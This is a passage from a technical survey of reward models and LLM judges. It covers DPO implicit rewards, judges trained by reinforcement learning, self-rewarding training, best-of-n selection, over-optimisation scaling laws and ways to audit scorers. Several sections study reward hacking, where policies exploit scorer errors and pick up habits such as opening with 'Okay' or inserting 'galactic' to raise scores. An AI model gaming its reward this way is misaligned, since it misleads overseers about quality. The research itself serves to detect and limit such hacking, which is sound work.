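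The contrast was sharper when they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. On unseen pairs from that dataset, explicit reward models were right about 94% of the time and the DPO-trained judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, the judge still got 87.2%, while the Bradley–Terry reward model scored below chance. Explicit models don't always fail this way. Those that Razin and colleagues trained on a different mathematics dataset did very well on the mathematics in RewardBench. On RewardBench's other categories, training lowered the judge's accuracy slightly, from 78.0% to 75.0%.

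Each of these figures for a reasoning judge comes from a majority vote over 32 judgements. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench for a judge trained on UltraFeedback. If the DPO-trained judge gains as much from voting, a single judgement would be right about 78% of the time, no better than the trained judge that doesn't reason. In that case, the advantage of reasoning in that test may come mostly from the extra computation.

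Training the judge on reasoning from stronger models gave mixed results. When the judge trained only on its own correct judgements, its accuracy reached at best 68.6% on UltraFeedback and 77.6% on RewardBench. Training only on GPT-4's judgements gave 62.6% and 70.5%, but training first on GPT-4's judgements and then on the judge's own in further rounds gave 71.7% and 78.3%. Starting with judgements from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy on UltraFeedback to 70.5%, but further rounds lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 77.1% to 63.4%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that reasoning too unlike what the smaller model would write itself generalises poorly to new tasks.

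### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first improved judges by writing better prompts, then by fine-tuning and DPO, and more recently by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its reasoning and a verdict and gets a reward if the verdict matches the label, so no one has to supply reasoning for it to learn from. *JURIST* (2026) trains judges for code, either using this reward with GRPO or using preference pairs made from right and wrong verdicts.

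Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, found that judges trained this way did substantially worse than a plain explicit reward model. They blame the all-or-nothing reward, which discards the Bradley–Terry assumption that has worked well for explicit models. Their alternative, DWRL, keeps it. The judge first writes a critique of one response, and the next turn asks whether the response is good. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of "Yes" for the better and the worse response, averaged over several critiques, the predicted chance of preferring the better one is

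p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

If the probability of "Yes" is 0.6 for the better response and 0.3 for the worse one, the predicted chance that the better response is preferred is 67%. As in DPO, each pair's weight in training is the probability given to the wrong choice, here 33%. Training makes critiques of the better response more likely if they led to a higher probability of "Yes" than the other critiques did, and makes such critiques of the worse response less likely.

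| Base model | Scorer | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Explicit reward model | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DWRL | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DWRL without the pair weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge trained with GRPO | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RM-R1, a published judge | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
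| Qwen2.5-7B | DWRL | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |

The pair weight accounts for most of DWRL's success, which supports the diagnosis. Written reasoning adds much less. DWRL beats the explicit model by 1.3 points on helpfulness, which is within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test, and by 4.4 points on mathematics, where working through a solution should help most.

Feng and colleagues tested the GRPO judges under hard conditions, with no examples of good judgements to start from and only one judgement per pair, without voting. They note that unreadable output can push a judge's accuracy below chance, and they report any such figure as 50%. DWRL avoids this problem by reading a probability instead of a written verdict. When *JURIST* builds preference pairs, it rejects malformed verdicts along with wrong ones. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a judge trained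 to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, advises measuring how many judgements finish and can be parsed within the length limit planned for training. One weakness is that the judge's developers compared it only with labels from other models, never with the preferences of people who speak Indian languages.

A reward for correct verdicts can also reinforce bad reasoning, because with two options a careless argument reaches the right verdict half the time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) adds a second reward for the judge's list of reasons. This reward matches the judge's reasons with those people gave and scores the list by average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons are near the top. Under the standard definition, a list of three whose first and third reasons match scores 0.83, and one whose second and third match scores 0.58. The method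 needs people to explain their choices, so it loses part of the reduction in human work that made outcome rewards attractive.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) combines imitation of selected judgements with DPO on pairs of judgements. It drops any case where all the readable judgements were wrong. Methods that learn from a judge's own attempts need at least one correct attempt per case, so the judge learns nothing from cases it always gets wrong.

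Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, have the judge propose criteria, write a marking guide for each, and score both responses against it. Using more criteria made an untrained Llama-3.1-8B more accurate, with a gain of 11.6% on reasoning tasks. But fine-tuning it on its own judgements made it worse, which they attribute to early mistakes that carry through the rest of a judgement.

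To fix this, they sample four pairs of scores for each criterion. They move criteria with wide score gaps between the two responses to the front of the list, and take the rejected examples for DPO from criteria on which the four samples conflict. This raised agreement with human preferences by 3.8 points over the starting model, compared with 2.8 for imitation alone. A version that works through several criteria in one long judgement scored 84.2, about the same as a Llama model almost nine times its size, which scored 84.0.

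### One model that writes and grades

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to each prompt, grades them itself, and pairs a higher-graded response with a lower-graded one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round. Each round is meant to improve the model's grading as well as its responses, although the pairs contain no examples of grading.

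*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models* ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 4,000 prompts in each. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1.00 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1.24 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 1.58 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 1.85 |

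After the first round, the model mainly learned to write longer responses. The researchers' own method, SCIR, trains the verdict and the implicit reward to agree. When either has a confidence above 70%, the loss pulls the other towards it. DPO then uses only the pairs where both rank the same response higher. With SCIR, the corrected win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds, and responses grew by 37%.

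On RewardBench, verdicts were more accurate where the two scores agreed, partly because two scorers agree more often on easy pairs. A test on plain Mistral-7B shows the contribution of agreement more clearly. The last round of the full method raised the corrected win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. Without the loss that enforces agreement, the rate still rose to 22.7%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the procedure. The implicit reward can also replace the verdict as the labeller, as the next section discusses.

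Garg and colleagues used their "Yes" score for one round of the same kind of training. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a training pair. The trained model averaged 54.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.1 using pairs chosen by an explicit reward model and 48.0 using pairs based on the model's grades. The paper gives the starting model's average as 53.5, which would make the gain from training only 0.9 points, but the five scores it lists average 50.8. Each result comes from a single run on 500 questions per benchmark, so the lead over the reward model could be chance. The lead over grades is larger and fits the earlier finding that responses often get the same grade.

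### Order, length and a model's own text

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first. Suppose one response is better by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds 1. The judge then prefers the better response with a probability of 82% when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 60%, close to the 62% it would give without the bias. This correction requires running the judge twice per pair, and it works only if the advantage of coming first is about the same in both orders.

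Feng and colleagues test pairwise judges by averaging accuracy over both orders of the two responses. SCIR averages over both orders and two wordings of the question. Training without this averaging lowered its final corrected win rate from 24.9% to 23.8%, a small effect for a single run. Garg and colleagues avoid order effects by showing the judge one response at a time. Liang and colleagues report how often the verdict stays the same when the order changes, but a judge that always picked the longer response would get a perfect score on that measure.

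Mahan and colleagues give an example of the preference for length. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other names sharks, whales and dolphins in a full sentence. The untrained judge chose the longer response as more detailed and comprehensive. The judge trained with DPO chose the short one on the grounds that the user had asked for two species. One example can't show how far training reduces the bias, especially if the labels themselves favour longer responses.

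SCIR corrects for length by subtracting 0.02 times a response's length from the judge's raw score. If length is counted in tokens, a response that is 100 tokens longer loses an extra 2 on the log-odds scale, enough to lower a 73% preference for it to 27%. Without the correction, the final model's responses were 7% longer and its corrected win rate was 23.4%. The correction is crude because it penalises a proof that needs the space as heavily as padding.

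A judge may also prefer text that its own model wrote. None of these training experiments measures that preference separately. In self-rewarding training, all the candidates come from the same model, so giving them all the same bonus would do no harm. The bonus would matter when a judge compares its own model's responses with those of another model or a person. If the judge instead prefers the most typical of its model's responses, that preference would affect how the candidates rank, and repeated rounds of training could strengthen it.

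## What happens when outputs are selected or trained on the score

A developer can use scores to keep the highest-scoring of several responses, to label new preference pairs for further training, or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. All three uses favour high-scoring responses, and a response can score high either because it is good or because the scorer has overrated it.

### Why selection magnifies errors

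Suppose a response's score is the sum of its target value and an error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). This scorer ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, about as many as the implicit reward does on unseen pairs from its own dataset. If we draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages 2.50 but its target value averages only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error, even though errors average zero over all responses. With a perfect scorer, the chosen response's target value would average 1.77.

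*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, for normally distributed values, the target's share of the rise in score is the target's variance divided by the sum of the target's and the errors' variances. The share is one half when both have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors instead had a standard deviation of 2, the share would be one fifth, and best-of-16 selection would raise the score by 3.95 and the target by 0.79.

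Under this rule, drawing more responses never lowers the target value. It can fall when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Take a scorer that is exactly right except that one response in a thousand, chosen at random, gets 10 points too many. It ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly. The table gives the averages for the selected response:

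| Responses drawn | Score, normal errors | Target, normal errors | Score, rare large errors | Target, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.69 | 1.37 |

With 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated response almost always gets the highest score. The scorer with 99.9% accuracy then selects worse responses than the one with 75% accuracy. If errors have no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, the target value of the selected response falls back to the average as the number of responses grows, because extreme scores then nearly always come from extreme errors.

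### Selecting solutions with a DPO-trained verifier

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used best-of-n selection for mathematics and programming. Their method trains a generator, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which ranks them. It runs in three rounds:

1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each training problem.
2. A program marks each solution right or wrong by comparing the final answer or running tests.
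3. The right solutions join the generator's training data, and all the solutions join the verifier's.
4. The researchers fine-tune the pretrained model on the enlarged data to get the next generator.

DPO then trains the verifier on pairs that each contain a right and a wrong solution to the same problem.

For the test, the generator produced 128 solutions per problem, and the researchers calculated how often the top-ranked solution in a random subset of 64 would be right. For example, suppose four solutions rank in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, and each subset has two solutions. The first solution ranks highest in three of the six possible subsets, the second in two and the third in one, so the accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

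V-STaR beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its accuracy stopped rising at about 16 candidates. A conventional verifier, trained on the same data to classify solutions as right or wrong, stopped benefiting after 4 candidates on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Both verifiers used adapters, so the comparison may not hold when all of a model's weights are trained.

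V-STaR ranks solutions by the verifier's raw probability, without dividing by the reference model's. Its results are therefore good evidence for using DPO to train verifiers, but only indirect evidence for the implicit reward. Leaving out the reference model may do little harm here, since doing so made little difference for most models in RewardBench's Reasoning category.

As in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the verifier that Hosseini and colleagues trained got worse at solving problems as it got better at ranking solutions. They also tried using it during training to choose which correct solutions the next generator should learn from, but this brought no substantial gain on the one programming dataset they tested.

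### Labelling pairs for another round of training

Labelling requires only the order of two responses, so it tolerates random errors better than selection does. In the example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is truly better than the lowest-scoring one about 99% of the time. Systematic errors don't average out this way. If a scorer overrates long responses, the highest-scoring response tends to be long and the lowest-scoring one short, so the next round of training teaches the policy to write longer responses.

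Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a correction for length into their method, DICE. It starts from a model that has already gone through DPO. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each response gets the score β log [π_current(y|x) / π_previous(y|x)] − α · length, with length in characters. In the first round, π_previous is the reference model from the original DPO training.
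3. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.
4. The new pairs are mixed with pairs from the original preference data, half of each in the main setting.
5. DPO trains the current policy on the mixture, with a copy of that policy as the new reference model.

A random search sets α so that the better and worse responses have similar average lengths. Without the correction, the better responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the worse ones. With α at 0.023, they averaged 21 characters shorter.

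The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr 7B started at 12.7% and Llama-3-8B at 18.2%.

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Pairs labelled by the model's own grades | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

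Most of Zephyr's gain depended on the length correction. After one round on new pairs alone, its win rate was 18.9% with the correction and 13.3% without it. Doubling α more than halved the average length of its responses and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. Chen and colleagues chose β for each method based on that method's AlpacaEval 2 results, which probably inflates all the figures somewhat. DICE also led on Arena-Hard, where the Llama model rose from 22.3% to 39.1%.

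They also compared scorers on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, and an explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%. But the test probably favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, which contains the responses that DICE's own score placed furthest apart. In Lin and colleagues' iterative training, an explicit reward model chose more useful pairs than the implicit reward did.

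Developers can also use the implicit reward to choose among pairs that already have labels. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Models trained on this subset beat models trained on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of the paper's comparisons. The method counts negative gaps as the smallest, so the subset includes pairs where the scorer's ranking contradicts the label. Some of these pairs will be difficult and others will be mislabelled.

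### Dividing a stronger model by a weaker one

DICE compares a model with its immediate predecessor. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, tested whether other pairs of models give a better score, using

log [π_strong(y|x) / π_weak(y|x)]

where the strong model follows human preferences better than the weak one. They tried 221 combinations of models from the Mistral and Llama families and measured each score's accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two models' results on Arena-Hard, and it was close to 50% when the gap was near zero.

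One test used models from successive rounds of DPO. The theory behind the implicit reward suggests dividing each model's probabilities by those of the previous round's model, which was its reference model. Dividing by the original base model's probabilities instead gave higher accuracy. A likely reason is that the log-ratio against the base model also includes the changes from earlier training. Xu and colleagues advise taking both models from the same family, which fits the poor results that Lambert and colleagues got with a mismatched reference model.

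The full method also sorts prompts into categories such as safety and mathematics, and adds instructions for the category before the prompt when either model computes its probability. With two Mistral-7B models this reached 82.6% on RewardBench. The categories resemble the benchmark's own, so accuracy on other data may be lower. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled this way raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 17.8 points, to 40.7%.

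*Dr. SoW* presents the method as a replacement for human labels. The method avoids collecting new labels, but the strong model has usually been trained on preference data, so the score still depends on those earlier judgements.

### The implicit reward in reinforcement learning

Training a policy by reinforcement learning on a frozen implicit reward may achieve nothing new. If the penalty for leaving the reference model has the same weight β as in DPO, the best possible policy is the DPO policy itself, as Chen and colleagues point out. With a different weight β′, the best policy is proportional to

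π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(β/β′)

Halving the penalty squares the ratio. In the earlier three-response example, this raises the probability of response C from 0.529 to 0.801. That is an improvement if the log-ratios are right, but it also amplifies their errors.

With no penalty, the best policy always writes the response with the highest ratio, which can be one that neither model would normally write. If DPO raises the probability of one response from 10% to 30%, its score with β at 0.1 is 0.11. If it raises another from one in a trillion to one in a million, perhaps as a side effect of training on other text, that response scores 1.38. Best-of-n would almost never draw the second response, but reinforcement learning can make it steadily more likely.

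Reinforcement learning can still help in practice, because training never reaches the theoretical optimum and developers use new prompts or a different starting policy. PRIME avoids the limit by retraining its scorer on checked answers while the policy learns.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding out when a rising score stops being useful requires the target value of every response, which is too expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them using best-of-n or PPO. This let them compare the small model's score with the large model's at every stage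 of optimisation.

The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in the large model's score closely followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b · log d) for PPO

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

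If normally distributed errors were the only problem, the large model's score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have another distribution or that something else also contributed to the decline. Larger reward models and more labels delayed it. Penalizing divergence from the starting policy didn't improve the large model's score at any given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

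DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the gap between two responses once the gap reaches a fixed size. They varied β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference model. With a small β, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

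IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, as its finite target gap would suggest. Larger models over-optimised less than smaller ones, and the smallest model's implicit reward depended most on length. Adding a length correction to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation. The formula for PPO fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d did too.

A follow-up to the 2022 experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asks how far a given amount of preference data allows a score to be pushed. Their theory treats responses as draws from a normal distribution. With K as the limit on the divergence, M as the number of comparisons, σ as the spread of target values and p as the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in the target can't exceed

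σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by about 38%.

Aouad and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with M up to 300,000. They then measured the highest target value that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. √M explained only 80.3%. Under either logarithmic fit, each additional comparison raises the peak by less than the one before. They did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning, or the implicit reward.

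### Penalties that change during training

The most recent work tries to correct the score while the policy trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) used explicit reward models to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for counselling and for creative writing. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add them, one at a time, to a list of penalties. A second model checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

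External benchmarks measured quality. "Reward-model score" is the average late in training.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark result | Final benchmark result | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

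Policies trained on the reward model alone earned higher rewards but wrote worse responses by the end. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Adding penalties slowed the decline but did not eliminate it, since both final results were still below the best ones. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage was similar with a judge from another developer.

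### Why accuracy does not predict training success

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of the policy. One reason is over-optimisation, since training can find and exploit rare errors that barely affect accuracy on a fixed test set.

Another reason is that a scorer can rank responses correctly and still give the policy too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) analyses how long reinforcement learning takes to raise the true reward by a given amount. The paper proves that progress is slow if the scores of the policy's own responses have low variance. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number for each response, a training step changes that number in proportion to

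π(y|x) · (score of y − average score)

Suppose a scorer gives three responses scores of 0, 0.1 and 3, and this ranking is correct. If one policy writes the first two equally often and almost never the third, its scores are only 0.05 from their average. If another policy writes the first and third equally often, its scores are 1.5 from their average, so each training step changes its parameters 30 times as much. The same accurate scorer therefore trains the second policy much faster. The best scorer depends on the policy being trained, so a benchmark that tests scorers alone can't identify it.

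Rescaling the scores, as GRPO does, would train the first policy faster but also enlarge the errors. The implicit reward's variance is also partly arbitrary, because its scale depends on the training settings.

### Frozen and updated scorers

A frozen scorer applies the same function throughout training, so a rise in the average score on a fixed set of prompts must come from changes in the policy's responses. But those responses drift from the text the scorer learned from, and its errors on them can grow without being visible in the score. Retraining the scorer on recent responses can reduce these errors, but scores from before and after retraining come from different functions. A higher average may then reflect a better policy, a scorer that rates the same responses higher, or both.

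When the scorer changes during training, the effect depends on where the new labels come from. V-STaR and PRIME use labels from programs that check answers, so the scorer's target stays the same. DICE gets most of its new information from the scorer itself. If the scorer initially overrates a confident tone, the first set of pairs will favor that tone, and the policy trained on those pairs supplies the next scores. The original preference pairs provide a fixed reference, and training Zephyr on an equal mix of original and new pairs worked better than using either alone. Chen and colleagues still saw no continued improvement from DICE beyond three rounds.

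Adding new labels that target known errors may not be enough either. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the worse response showed one of the habits they had found. Its accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new model again improved and then got worse, this time mostly through different habits.

Subtracting penalties from the score is a compromise, since the reward model stays frozen and only the list of penalties changes. Total rewards from different training steps still aren't comparable, because the same response can score 0.5 lower from one step to the next when a new penalty takes effect. The list also can't prevent a habit from forming, since each penalty is added only after the habit has appeared in the policy's responses.

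## How to check a scorer's judgements

A scorer's errors can't be found from its scores alone, so every check compares the scores with something else. The strongest comparison is with the target function itself. If nobody can compute that, people can label new responses, which is slower and noisier. Public benchmarks and tests with altered wording take less effort, but they are weaker evidence of how the scorer will do on a particular policy's output.

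### When the target function can be computed

The target may be a formula, a set of unit tests, or a large reward model used in place of people, as in the over-optimisation experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A developer samples fresh responses from the policy that the scorer will rank or train, perhaps 32 for each of several hundred prompts, and computes each response's score and target value. An old test set is a poor substitute, because scorers lose accuracy on unfamiliar text.

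The simplest thing to compare is the order. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that the scorer ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so without ties a pairwise accuracy of 75% is a correlation of 0.5. The developer should compute it for each prompt separately and then average, because the implicit reward contains an unknown constant for each prompt. Two prompts with three responses each show what goes wrong otherwise:

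| Prompt | Target values | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

The order within each prompt is perfect. Across all six responses, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between score and target is −0.79.

To check the gaps, the developer subtracts each prompt's average from both columns and plots one against the other. A straight line through zero means the scorer preserves the gaps, and the line's slope converts scores into the target's units (here, by a factor of 10). A curve means the scorer gets the order right but not the gaps. The gaps matter for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n, so a DPO scorer trained on yes-or-no labels can fail this check and still select well.

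The last comparison is the target value of the best-of-n pick as n grows. One sample is enough for every n. If N responses stand in order of score, the one in place i is the top scorer of a random subset of n with probability

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose six responses, from the highest score to the lowest, have target values of 0, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The scorer ranks 10 of the 15 pairs correctly, but its top choice is the worst response. For n from 1 to 6, the expected target value of the pick is 2.50, 2.67, 2.25, 1.60, 0.83 and 0. Selecting from two responses helps slightly, and selecting from more does harm. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew such curves for up to 32 responses with checkable answers. On a set of programming problems, the curves for many reward models turned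 down as n grew.

Even this check covers only what the policy writes now, so a developer who trains on the score has to repeat it as the policy changes. Averages such as PoEM's coverage score can also hide a rare response on which the scorer is badly wrong. If 3,000 sampled responses contain no such error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). As an earlier example showed, large errors at that rate can spoil best-of-1,000 selection.

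### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes EPIC, a method that condenses such comparisons into a single number. EPIC first removes differences that don't change which policy is best, then compares what remains.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change EPIC. For token rewards, neither do the shifts described in the section on token scores, which only move credit from one token to another. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change EPIC either, because the same policy still has the highest average reward.

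For whole responses the calculation is short. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the target values, compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two, and take

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the gaps match except for scale, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are reversed. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. In the two-prompt example, the distance is 0 even though the correlation across all six responses is negative.

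*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) generalises the idea. It removes the irrelevant differences, divides each reward function by a measure of its size, and then measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimising one function when the other is the real objective, which EPIC doesn't guarantee in general. For whole responses, though, a STARC distance based on squared differences over the same sample is twice the EPIC distance, so the choice makes little practical difference. The guarantee covers all possible responses, but a developer can only average over a sample.

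Ignoring scale can also mislead when training includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β, so training with two scorers at distance zero can produce quite different policies. A developer who plans to use the penalty should report the slope along with the distance.

The same formula can compare two scorers when nobody knows the target. A large distance between them means that at least one is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show which one.

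### New labels from people

When the target is human preference, the best available check is to have people compare new responses from the policy in use, without seeing the scores. Comparing randomly chosen pairs measures the scorer's average accuracy. For best-of-n, comparing the scorer's pick with a random response to the same prompt, at several values of n, is more informative. If people prefer the pick from 64 candidates over the random response no more often than they prefer the pick from 16, the extra candidates aren't helping.

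Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy that any scorer can reach, but the limit can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If each person makes the majority's choice with the same probability q on every pair, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.73 when q is 0.84. A scorer that always predicted the majority's choice would then match 84% of individual labels. If people instead all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, but no scorer can exceed 73% accuracy. A measured accuracy of 72% could be 1 point below the limit or 12 points below it. Collecting several labels for some of the pairs narrows the range of possible limits.

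Sample size limits what the labels can show. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on an accuracy p measured on n pairs is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4 points. If two scorers are tested on independent samples, each needs about 1,800 pairs for a measured difference of 3 points to be statistically significant. With that many pairs, a true difference of 3 points would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,600 pairs each.

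Comparing two scorers takes fewer labelled pairs if both judge the same ones. Pairs that both scorers get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only the disagreements add noise. If exactly one scorer is right on 20% of the pairs, about 850 labelled pairs compare the scorers as precisely as two separate samples of 1,800 each. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt usually aren't. If the results for pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.25, then 500 pairs from 100 prompts are only as informative as 250 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to 5.7.

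An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, judging by length alone matched users' choices 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for an explicit reward model with 340 billion parameters. Comparing a scorer with human labels can't reveal a mistake that the labellers share with it, such as the liking for copied sentences in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. To find such mistakes, a developer needs a smaller set of pairs that experts have checked against sources.

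### Changing the wording but not the meaning

If two responses keep their meaning, a good scorer's preference between them should survive a change of wording. The implicit reward failed an extreme version of this test when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers. Reward Auditor, which Zang and colleagues first released in December 2025, turns the idea into a statistical test:

1. For each preference pair, compute the scorer's confidence, which is the logistic function of the better response's score minus the worse one's.
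2. Change the wording of the prompt or of both responses, and compute the confidence again.
3. Take the drop in confidence for every pair. The mean drop divided by its standard deviation is the effect size.
4. Flip the signs of the drops at random, many times. If the change is harmless, drops and rises are equally likely, so the flipped data show what chance alone would produce.

If c of B random versions have a test statistic at least as large as the real version's, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if B is 999 and c is 4, the p-value is 0.005. The test can detect a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, even though this would not change accuracy. The method runs ten such tests on a scorer, so it also adjusts the thresholds to limit false alarms.

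Five of the ten changes affect the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, a longer version, Markdown formatting, translation, and a translation that is also longer and formatted. Some of these changes don't strictly preserve meaning, because a longer version adds content and a synonym can make a technical term inaccurate, so some loss of confidence may be justified.

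Zang and colleagues audited 26 scorers on chat pairs from *RM-Bench*. In their table, 22 scorers show a significant drop after at least one change to the responses, and 15 of those also do after a change to the prompt, although the researchers write that 21 failed on both. Translation and synonyms caused the most trouble. Drops were smaller in mathematics and code, which the researchers interpret as robustness. But many scorers are barely better than chance on those parts of *RM-Bench*, and a scorer's confidence can't drop much if it is low to begin with.

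The evidence on DPO-based scorers comes down to two models with opposite results. These are their effect sizes for the changes to responses:

| Change | Tülu 2 DPO 13B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
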